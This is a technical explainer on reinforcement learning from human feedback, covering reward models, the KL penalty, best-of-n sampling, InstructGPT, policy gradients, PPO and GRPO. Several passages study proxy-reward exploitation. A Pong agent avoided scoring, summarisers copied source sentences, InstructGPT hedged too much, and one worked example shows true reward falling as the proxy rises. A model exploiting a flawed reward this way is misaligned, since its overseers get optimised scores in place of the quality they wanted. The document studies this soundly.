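# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: optimising a language model against a learned reward

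## The three training stages and the choice left at the third

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot easily write a rule for it. People compare samples of a system's behaviour, and a second model learns to predict which sample they will prefer. The system is then trained to produce behaviour that the second model scores highly. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its use in OpenAI's ChatGPT and later in Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama models and Nvidia's Nemotron.

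Language models are usually trained this way in three stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers, fit a reward model to human comparisons, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) followed these steps to make OpenAI's InstructGPT, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They worked with 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for the demonstrations, 33,000 for the comparisons, and 31,000 without human labels for the optimisation.

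By 2026 this recipe has become one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after pretraining. It is often used alongside reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer or running a test. The model released with *Rufus-Air* (2026) was trained against a learned reward model, while *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers trained no reward model because a program could check the answer to every prompt they used.

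### From predicting text to answering questions

The first stage, pretraining, adjusts a neural network's weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The result, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert also gives a real example, in which Llama 3.1 405B Base was prompted with the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006. It produced the name George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the years of the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of his presidency, then stopped.

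Supervised fine-tuning makes the first part of that change. People, or now often other models, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations with the same next-token objective as before. Developers usually exclude the prompt tokens from this objective so that the model learns to produce answers rather than imitate users.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that good demonstrations are expensive to write and that a fixed set does not adapt when users' preferences change. For qualities such as tact, tone or harmlessness, there is also rarely one correct response that a model could copy. Most people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one, so the reward model is trained on comparisons.

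### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer, which assigns probabilities to tokens, with a layer that has one output. To create the training data, labellers pick the better of two responses to the same prompt.

Nobody tells the reward model what number a response deserves, so it needs some rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

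P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction because only the gap matters, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

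Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is −ln P(chosen response). In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if B, so the comparisons that the model predicted wrongly change its weights the most.

### Learned and true rewards in games

Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, developed this approach on simulated robots and Atari video games. As an agent acted, a person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better of each pair. A reward model learned from these choices. These steps ran at the same time, so the agent's new behaviour kept supplying clips to compare. To allow for human error, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random.

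The environments already had their own scores, such as points in a game, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to check its performance. This set-up separates the *proxy reward*, which is the reward model's score that training pushes up, from the *true reward*, which is the quality that this score stands for. On eight robotics tasks, about 700 comparisons brought the agent close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with direct access to the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no reward function was available.

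In one of their control experiments, the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The agent in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured part of the true reward from the agent's early play. As the agent improved, it reached situations that the early clips had not covered, and there the model was a poor proxy for the true reward.

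*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later added demonstrations. The agents first imitated expert play, then improved on it with a learned reward, the order that language-model developers later adopted.

### Language models and the KL penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to text, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

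A text model differs from an untrained game-playing agent in having something to lose. It already writes fluent sentences, and a reward model that has only seen fluent sentences may give high scores to text that no person would accept. Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept a frozen copy of the starting model, the *reference model*, and penalised the policy for moving away from it. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

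KL(policy, reference) = the sum over all responses y of policy(y) × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)]

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. If a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, a policy that gives A 90% and B 10% has a divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or 0.37 nats. An unchanged policy would have a divergence of 0, and one that always chose A would have a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The divergence can be far larger when the policy favours a response the reference model rarely gives. If the reference model had given A only 1%, a policy that always chose A would have a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

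The policy then trains on a modified reward:

R = r − β × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)]

On average, the second term equals β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The best policy under this reward multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so they sum to one. If A scores one point more than B in the even-odds example, a β of 0.46 gives the 90–10 split above, and a β of 0.1 makes the policy produce A more than 99.99% of the time.

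In the experiments on style, the policy continued a passage of fiction by 24 tokens, and the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats for descriptive text. At 10 nats, a typical response from the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model, which is a factor of only about 1.5 per token. The penalty also helped define the task, since labellers judged the style and the researchers relied on the penalty for coherence. Without it, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

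After training on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations that labellers preferred to the untrained model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Training the model to summarise used 60,000 comparisons. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, yet the model was mostly copying. It took 98% of the sentences in its news summaries whole from the source, and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries to be free of unsupported statements, against 6 of 30 from the untrained model. But they had wanted a model that could summarise in its own words. They had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and had said nothing about copying, and they suspected that some labellers were checking for copied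 sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

A reward model can fail as a proxy in two ways. It may predict the labellers' choices badly, as in Pong when the comparisons were out of date, or it may predict them well when those choices poorly reflect what the researchers wanted. The choices are also noisy. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four samples, they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Most text has no equivalent of a game score to settle such disagreements, so experimenters have to estimate the true reward from fresh human judgements or from a stronger "gold" reward model used in their place.

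### Training the policy or sampling from it

After the first two stages, a developer has a fine-tuned model that can write many different responses to a prompt and a reward model that can score them. The developer doesn't strictly need any more human labels, but still has to choose how to use the scores.

The developer can train the policy against the reward model. The policy writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the better-scoring responses more likely. The early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. Training continues until a single response to a new prompt tends to score well. The computation for this training is done before release, and afterwards the policy writes one response per question.

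Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights unchanged, have the model write n responses to each question, and show the user only the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling. In the example with even odds, sampling twice returns the better response three times in four. This method needs no further training, but the developer has to generate and score n responses to every question for as long as the model is in use.

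Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both select for the proxy reward. If the reward model overrates long answers, training makes them more common, and best-of-n picks them from its samples. The two methods can still differ in how much compute they use, how far they shift the distribution of responses for a given gain in score, and how the true reward changes as the proxy score rises.

A third view is that a developer can get a better policy without reinforcement learning and without sampling n responses to every user's question. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several responses to each training prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the language model trains on the selected ones by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues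 call methods like DPO "one-stage" because they merge fitting the reward and optimising the policy. Lambert considers both rejection sampling and DPO far simpler than getting reinforcement learning to work. But he thinks that methods using reinforcement learning keep winning out, though he admits that their advantage is hard to quantify.

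## The case for training the model against the reward

Supporters of training argue mainly that it reduces the computation needed for each answer. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes an excellent response to some prompt only one time in ten. With best-of-n sampling, the developer has to generate several responses every time a user sends that prompt, while training can make excellent responses common enough for one sample to suffice. To answer a million questions, best-of-16 generates 16 million responses, while a trained policy generates one million.

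In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) put this argument in mathematical form. They show that training with a KL penalty has the same target distribution over responses as several methods that sample responses and select among them. Developers can do the computation needed to approach that target either during training or at inference, when the model answers users.

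### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

J(policy) = average reward of the policy's responses − β × KL(policy, reference)

This is the average of the modified reward R that Ziegler and colleagues used. It has an exact solution, which one can find by asking when there is nothing left to gain from moving probability between responses. Giving response y a little more probability changes J at the rate

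r(y) − β × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)] − β

If this rate were higher for one response than for another, moving probability from the lower to the higher would raise J. At the maximum, the rate must therefore be equal for all responses. The last β is the same for all of them anyway, so for some constant c

r(y) − β × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)] = c

Rearranging gives policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) × exp(−c/β). The probabilities have to add up to one, which fixes c, and the best policy is

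optimum(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses.

Fan (2026) works through this derivation and its conditions in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. β must be positive, the rewards must have an upper limit, and the policy may use only responses that the reference model could also give. J is then strictly concave, so it has a single peak and no other policy does as well.

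The formula also shows how far any other policy falls short. It implies that r(y) = β × ln[optimum(y) / reference(y)] + β × ln Z, and putting this into J gives

J(policy) = β × ln Z − β × KL(policy, optimum)

The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this approach. The term β × ln Z doesn't depend on the policy, so training can raise J only by bringing the policy closer to the optimum. The divergence in this equation measures distance from the optimum, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from the reference model.

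Developers can't calculate the optimum directly, because Z is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^113 responses of just 24 tokens. Developers therefore have to approximate the optimum, either by sampling or by training.

### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference model can give three responses to a prompt, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, which add up to Z = 2.15. Dividing by Z gives the optimal probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The table shows the optimum for this and other values of β.

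| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

β works as an exchange rate, since each nat of divergence costs β points of reward. At β = 1, the optimum earns an average reward of 1.065 and pays 0.297 for its divergence, which leaves about 0.77. The unchanged reference model pays nothing and keeps its 0.50. A policy that always gave C would earn 2 but pay 2.30, leaving it at −0.30, worse than no training at all. At β = 0.5, always giving C would be worth 0.85, which beats the reference model but still falls short of the optimum's 1.06.

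Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward model's scores. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect, because Z grows in proportion and cancels it. Ouyang and colleagues could therefore shift their reward model's scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, without changing the best policy.

### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

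The same formula appears in statistics as Bayes' rule. A statistician starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by a number measuring how strongly the evidence supports that possibility, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. In the example at β = 1, the prior favours A over C by six to one, the evidence favours C over A by 7.4 to one, and the posterior favours C by about 1.2 to one.

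On this reading, the KL penalty does more than hold the policy back. Without it, training would maximise average reward alone, and the best policy would always give the top-scoring response, or choose among several that tied. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse*. They point out that neither a better reward model nor a more thorough search would prevent it, because that objective penalises any probability placed on a lower-scoring response. Researchers had already observed milder symptoms, such as repetition and a loss of fluency and variety, in translation, summarisation, story generation and code.

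Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to care about the whole distribution of outputs even when a user wants only the best one, such as a single summary, though they accept that there is a case for considering only the best. First, a model that spreads its probability sensibly gives a measure of its own uncertainty, which is useful where mistakes are serious. Second, the single most likely output is often poor, and methods that draw on many outputs, such as taking the most common final answer, can improve on it.

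Some developers now train without a penalty when a program checks the answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, includes a training run of the open model OLMo-2-7B with a verifiable reward and β set to zero. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, which the lecture describes as healthy. A pass-or-fail reward is less likely to cause collapse, because all correct responses score the same and a policy can reach the maximum without settling on one of them. Nothing in the objective preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among the correct responses when β is exactly zero, whereas a very small positive β would preserve them.

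Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that it succeeds because it moves the policy towards a sensible target distribution, and that maximising reward is incidental. They note that reinforcement learning without the KL penalty tends to degenerate, while a method called generative distributional control gets comparable results by minimising a different divergence, which does not correspond to reinforcement learning. If they are right, the argument for searching once and storing the result in the weights doesn't depend on the training algorithm. They also admit that their account is incomplete. It does not explain why average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments at Anthropic, and it offers developers little help in choosing settings such as β.

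### Building the search into the weights

Statisticians have two main ways to approximate a posterior they cannot calculate. They can draw samples and filter or reweight them, or they can use *variational inference*, which means choosing a family of distributions that is easy to work with and adjusting its parameters to get as close to the posterior as possible. Training with a KL penalty is variational inference in which the family is all the distributions the language model's weights can produce. Korbak and colleagues regard filtering a model's outputs as the sampling approach to the same problem.

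For a small example, filtering can reproduce the optimum exactly. Dai and Du describe a procedure in which the developer draws a response from the reference model, keeps it with probability exp((r − highest possible r)/β), and otherwise discards it and draws again. With the three responses above and β = 1, the developer always keeps C, keeps B 37% of the time and keeps A 14% of the time. About 29% of draws are kept, so each answer takes an average of 3.4 draws. At β = 0.5, it takes 6.6. As β gets smaller still, the average approaches ten, because almost every response kept is C and the reference model gives C one time in ten. If C had a reference probability of one in a thousand, the average would approach a thousand draws.

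A policy that had learned the optimum would need one draw in each case. Dai and Du call this *amortisation*, by analogy with spreading a single large payment over many years. The developer does the search during training, which spreads the benefit over all the questions users ask later.

Timings in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) partly support this view. Ordinary sampling was extremely fast, while methods based on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly propose changes to a response and accept or reject them, were too slow for efficient use. But beam search, which extends several partial responses at once and keeps the most promising, took only a little longer than ordinary sampling. The time saved by training therefore depends on which search method it replaces.

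Amortisation also ties the policy to one reward. A developer who samples and selects can switch to a new reward model immediately, while a trained policy needs more training. Two methods that share a target also don't necessarily work equally well. Dai and Du say that their framework explains how methods are related but doesn't show which performs better, so comparing their performance takes experiments.

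### InstructGPT as a demonstration

InstructGPT was the best-known early system to show that this approach could work on the wide range of requests that real users make. Contractors wrote about 89% of the prompts for its demonstrations, because customers of OpenAI's API, through which developers send prompts to its models, had rarely given the original GPT-3 direct instructions. Once an early version trained on demonstrations was available, customers sent it more suitable requests, and they supplied about 80% of the prompts for the comparisons and all of those for the reinforcement learning. About 46% of the API prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and smaller shares were open questions or requests for ideas. More than 96% of the data was in English.

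For each comparison prompt, Ouyang and colleagues had a labeller rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, far more than asking for one choice at a time would produce. They trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. A larger reward model might have predicted choices better, but its training was less stable and the reinforcement learning would have needed much more compute.

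In a separate test, the researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward models agreed with a labeller nearly as often as another labeller would.

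In the final stage, Ouyang and colleagues sampled 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt. They used PPO and applied the KL penalty at every token. For the version they called InstructGPT, they also mixed in training on ordinary pretraining text to limit the drop in performance on other benchmarks. This addition made little difference to labellers' preferences.

Labellers compared the models' responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They rated each response from 1 to 7 and chose between pairs of responses from different models. The original GPT-3 did worst. It did better when the researchers put examples of following instructions before each prompt. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour on these examples, competing to write the best version. Supervised fine-tuning did better still, and the models trained with reinforcement learning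 did best.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with the added examples in 71% (±4 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This result especially supports the argument from cost, because a model with less than a hundredth of the parameters costs much less to run per answer. But the smaller model had been through supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

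The comparison with supervised fine-tuning alone is more informative about the last stage. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size 73.4% of the time, where 50% would have meant no difference. This large gap reflects more than the choice of algorithm. The reinforcement learning used information from the comparisons, while the supervised model had learned only from demonstrations. It also started from a slightly different supervised model, which had gone through the demonstrations twice with some pretraining text mixed in, while the baseline had gone through them 16 times.

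Ouyang and colleagues' baselines did not include best-of-n sampling, in which the supervised model generates several answers and the same reward model picks the best. Their results are good evidence that optimising for a learned reward improves answers, but they do not show whether training improves them more than best-of-n sampling would.

A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labellers who had produced it. The researchers also worried that their test was unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the prompts for InstructGPT models. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although the largest InstructGPT model lost a little of its advantage.

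OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The announcement suggests that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. This fits the formula for the optimum, which can only multiply the probabilities that the reference model already gives. For a response to go from odds of one in a billion to even odds, its reward would have to exceed that of the alternatives by about 21 times β. Training against a reward is therefore much better at making occasional good responses common than at producing ones the model would almost never write.

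### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that training brings the policy close to the optimum, and that the reward is worth maximising. Korbak and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Training can fall short of the optimum even when the reward is well chosen, and it can also succeed in maximising a badly chosen reward.

The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, as if a developer could set the probability of every response directly. A real policy uses one set of weights for all prompts, and there may be no weights that match the optimum on every prompt. Algorithms such as PPO also use approximations to J, and Fan does not claim that they reach the maximum of J.

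When the policy can't match the optimum, the KL divergence affects which mistakes it makes. In the example at β = 1, the optimum gives A 28% of the time. A policy that never gave A, but gave B and C in the right proportion, would score 0.33 lower on J. If there were also a response that the optimum gave one time in a million, a policy that gave it 10% of the time would score 1.06 lower. Training therefore does more to discourage responses that the optimum avoids than to preserve all the ones it includes. Dai and Du warn that the policy may concentrate on a few high-probability kinds of response and drop others that also scored well.

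Even a perfect optimiser would depend on the reward model. Suppose people actually value the three responses at 0, 1 and −1, because C contains a plausible mistake that the reward model cannot detect. The reference model's average true reward is 0.2, and its average proxy reward is 0.5. At the optimum for β = 1, the true reward falls to 0.04 while the proxy reward rises to 1.06. For β = 0.5, the true reward is −0.39 and the proxy reward is 1.59. A larger β limits this damage, as Dai and Du note, but it also limits real improvements when the reward model is right.

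InstructGPT's labelling instructions contained a mismatch of this kind. The researchers asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when collecting the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which they said were what they really cared about. The model also hedged too much. When asked what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it said there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the optimiser had worked as intended, and a stronger one might have made the hedging worse.

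## How the model's weights are updated

Training moves a policy towards the optimum through many small changes to the language model's weights. Developers usually make these changes with *policy gradients*, a family of methods that raise the probability of sampled responses with above-average reward and lower the probability of the rest. The main algorithms share this basic update but differ in how they estimate the average and how they limit each change. These choices affect how many models a developer must hold in memory.

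### One training step

A typical step runs in this order:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The current policy samples one or more responses to each prompt.
3. The reward model scores each finished response.
4. The program subtracts the KL term, β × ln[policy(y) / reference(y)], from the score. To find the two probabilities, it runs the policy and the frozen reference model over the same text.
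5. The program subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of what the policy usually earns on that prompt. The result is the response's *advantage*.
6. The program changes the weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The updated policy then generates the next batch of responses. Because these responses come from a recent version of the policy, their scores reflect its current behaviour. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) used batches of 512 responses for a summarisation task, made two updates from each batch, and trained for 600 steps.

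### Why the score cannot simply be differentiated

In supervised fine-tuning, the program can calculate how a tiny change in each weight would alter the probability of the demonstrated text, and adjust the weights accordingly. It can't calculate the effect on the reward model's score in the same way, because the policy's weights set only the probabilities of tokens. The text is drawn at random from those probabilities, and the reward model receives only the text.

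Suppose a small change in the weights raises the probability of the token "Paris" from 70% to 70.1%. With the same random numbers, 999 draws in 1,000 would produce the same token as before, and the score wouldn't change. In the other draw, the token would switch and the score would jump. The slope of the score is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't show which way to move the weights.

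The average score over all possible responses changes smoothly with the model's weights, because each response counts in proportion to its probability. Policy-gradient methods estimate the slope of this average.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Let ∇ stand for the gradient, which lists the rate of change with respect to every weight. For one prompt, treating each response's reward R(y) as fixed,

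average reward = the sum over all responses y of policy(y) × R(y)

∇(average reward) = the sum over all responses y of R(y) × ∇policy(y)

There are far too many responses to add up. But if each term contained the factor policy(y), the sum would be an average over the policy's own responses, and the program could estimate it by sampling. The derivative of ln x is 1/x, so

∇ln policy(y) = ∇policy(y) / policy(y)

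and therefore ∇policy(y) = policy(y) × ∇ln policy(y). Substituting this into the sum gives

∇(average reward) = the average of R(y) × ∇ln policy(y) over responses sampled from the policy

A policy-gradient update is like supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with each response weighted by its reward. Both change the log-probability of a response, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning raises it, while a policy-gradient update with a negative weight makes the response less likely. The update doesn't require differentiating the reward model, so a unit test or a person could supply the reward instead.

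One part of the reward, the KL term, depends on the weights. Differentiating it adds −β × ∇ln policy(y), which averages to zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

### Why a baseline reduces noise without bias

Let b be any number that doesn't depend on which response the policy happens to sample. Subtracting b from every reward changes the average gradient by b times

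the sum over y of policy(y) × ∇ln policy(y) = the sum over y of ∇policy(y) = ∇(1) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to one. A baseline therefore introduces no bias, but it can greatly reduce the variation between samples.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The calculation here omits the KL term and assumes that the policy has one adjustable number for each response, which it converts into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. For C's number, ∇ln policy(y) is 0.9 if the policy samples C and −0.1 if it samples A or B. The true gradient is 0.15. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an estimate of 0 for A, −0.1 for B or 1.8 for C, with a standard deviation of 0.55. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 from each reward reduces the standard deviation to 0.40.

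A baseline helps much more when rewards are far from zero. Adding 100 to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, but the three possible estimates become −10, −10.1 and 91.8. They still average 0.15, with a standard deviation of about 30.6. Bringing the typical error down to the size of the gradient would take about 41,500 samples, compared with about seven with a baseline of 100.5.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest algorithm of this kind. A common baseline for it is the running average of all rewards so far, which takes almost no computation but is the same for easy and hard prompts.

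### Proximal policy optimisation

Generating responses is slow, so developers often want several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting samples from one distribution to estimate an average under another. Here the weight for each token is

ratio = current policy(token) / old policy(token)

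where the old policy is the version that generated the batch. A token that the current policy would produce twice as often counts double.

Too many updates on one batch can still change the policy drastically on the strength of a few samples. PPO, introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits this by *clipping* the ratio. For a token with advantage A, it maximises

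min[ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Schulman and colleagues suggested an ε of 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 10%. If the token's advantage is positive, the objective rises with the probability up to 12% and is flat beyond that. If the advantage is negative, the objective rises as the probability falls to 8% and is flat below that.

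Taking the minimum keeps the clip from blocking corrections. For example, updates for other tokens may have lowered the probability of a token with a positive advantage to 5%. The unclipped term is then smaller than the clipped one, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back up.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the version with no limit averaged −0.39, because on one task it did far worse than acting at random. A KL penalty in place of the clip averaged 0.74 at its best setting. That penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, whereas the penalty in RLHF measures distance from the reference model.

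PPO also uses a more detailed baseline. A *value model*, usually another language model with a single output, takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. It is trained alongside the policy to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Lambert gives the example of a response whose final reward is 0.73, for which the predictions rise from 0.45 through 0.55, 0.62, 0.68 and 0.71 to 0.73. Subtracting each prediction from the final reward gives the first position an advantage of 0.28 and the last an advantage of 0.

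Another option is to credit each token only with how much the value model's prediction changes right after it, which would give the first position 0.10. This is less noisy because it doesn't depend on what the policy wrote afterwards, but it is biased if the value model is wrong. PPO implementations usually blend the two methods with *generalised advantage estimation*. Its setting λ runs from 0, which uses only the next change, to 1, which uses the whole outcome. At the common setting of 0.95, the first position would get 0.26.

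For language models, PPO usually applies the KL penalty at each token. Every token receives a reward of −β × ln[policy(token) / reference(token)], and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The value model learns to predict the total of these rewards.

PPO therefore needs four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. If each had 7 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would take 56 gigabytes. Training the policy and value model takes more memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) notes that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, but developers can use a smaller one. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from their reward model, according to Lambert. It had 6 billion parameters, so it added relatively little to the memory needed for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

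### The clip and the KL penalty

The clip limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts over the whole of training. Small changes can accumulate despite the clip because the old policy in the clipped ratio is replaced with each new batch. If a token's probability rose by 20% on each of 25 batches, it would grow by a factor of 95, from 0.1% to 9.5%, without passing the clip's upper limit. The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference model, so by then the penalty on that token would be β × ln 95, or about 4.6β. Limiting drift does not guarantee that the true reward keeps rising.

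The clip also does nothing on the first update from a batch, when the current and old policies are identical and every ratio is one. Lambert notes that developers of language models often make only one update per batch, so of the two, only the KL penalty has any effect. But the algorithm DAPO makes 16 updates per batch, and the developers of Tülu 3 made four for their models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They made only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep its training stable.

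### Comparing responses to the same prompt

A developer can avoid the value model by sampling several responses to each prompt and comparing their rewards. This requires more samples per prompt, but the baseline comes from the current policy and needs no training.

*REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO) gives each response a baseline equal to the average reward of the other responses. If four responses earn rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1, their baselines are 0.67, 1, 1.33 and 1, and their advantages (reward minus baseline) are 1.33, 0, −1.33 and 0. Leaving out a response's own reward makes its baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased.

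*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, subtracts the whole group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In the same example, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by three rather than four when averaging the squared differences, and get 1.22 instead of 1.41.

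Subtracting the whole group's average would make little difference by itself. It gives 1, 0, −1 and 0, which is three-quarters of the RLOO advantage for every response, so a larger learning rate could compensate. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it changes the relative weight of different prompts. If the rewards had been 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, RLOO's advantages would be a tenth as large, while GRPO's would stay the same. With a pass-or-fail reward, the division multiplies the advantages by about 3 for a prompt where one response in eight passes, and by 2 for a prompt where half pass.

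A variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division to remove the extra weight it puts on prompts that the policy almost always passes or almost always fails. Lambert sees a drawback, because a hard prompt with a single success may be especially useful to learn from.

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio for each token, but gives every token in a response the same advantage. It also adds the KL penalty directly to the training loss, whereas PPO and RLOO usually subtract it from the reward. The standard version averages the loss over each response's tokens before averaging over responses, so each token has a weight of 1/4 in a four-token response and 1/7 in a seven-token response. This penalises a long bad answer less per token than a short one, which can encourage the policy to make its bad answers longer. DAPO instead gives every token in the batch equal weight, and Dr. GRPO divides each response's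 total loss by a fixed maximum length.

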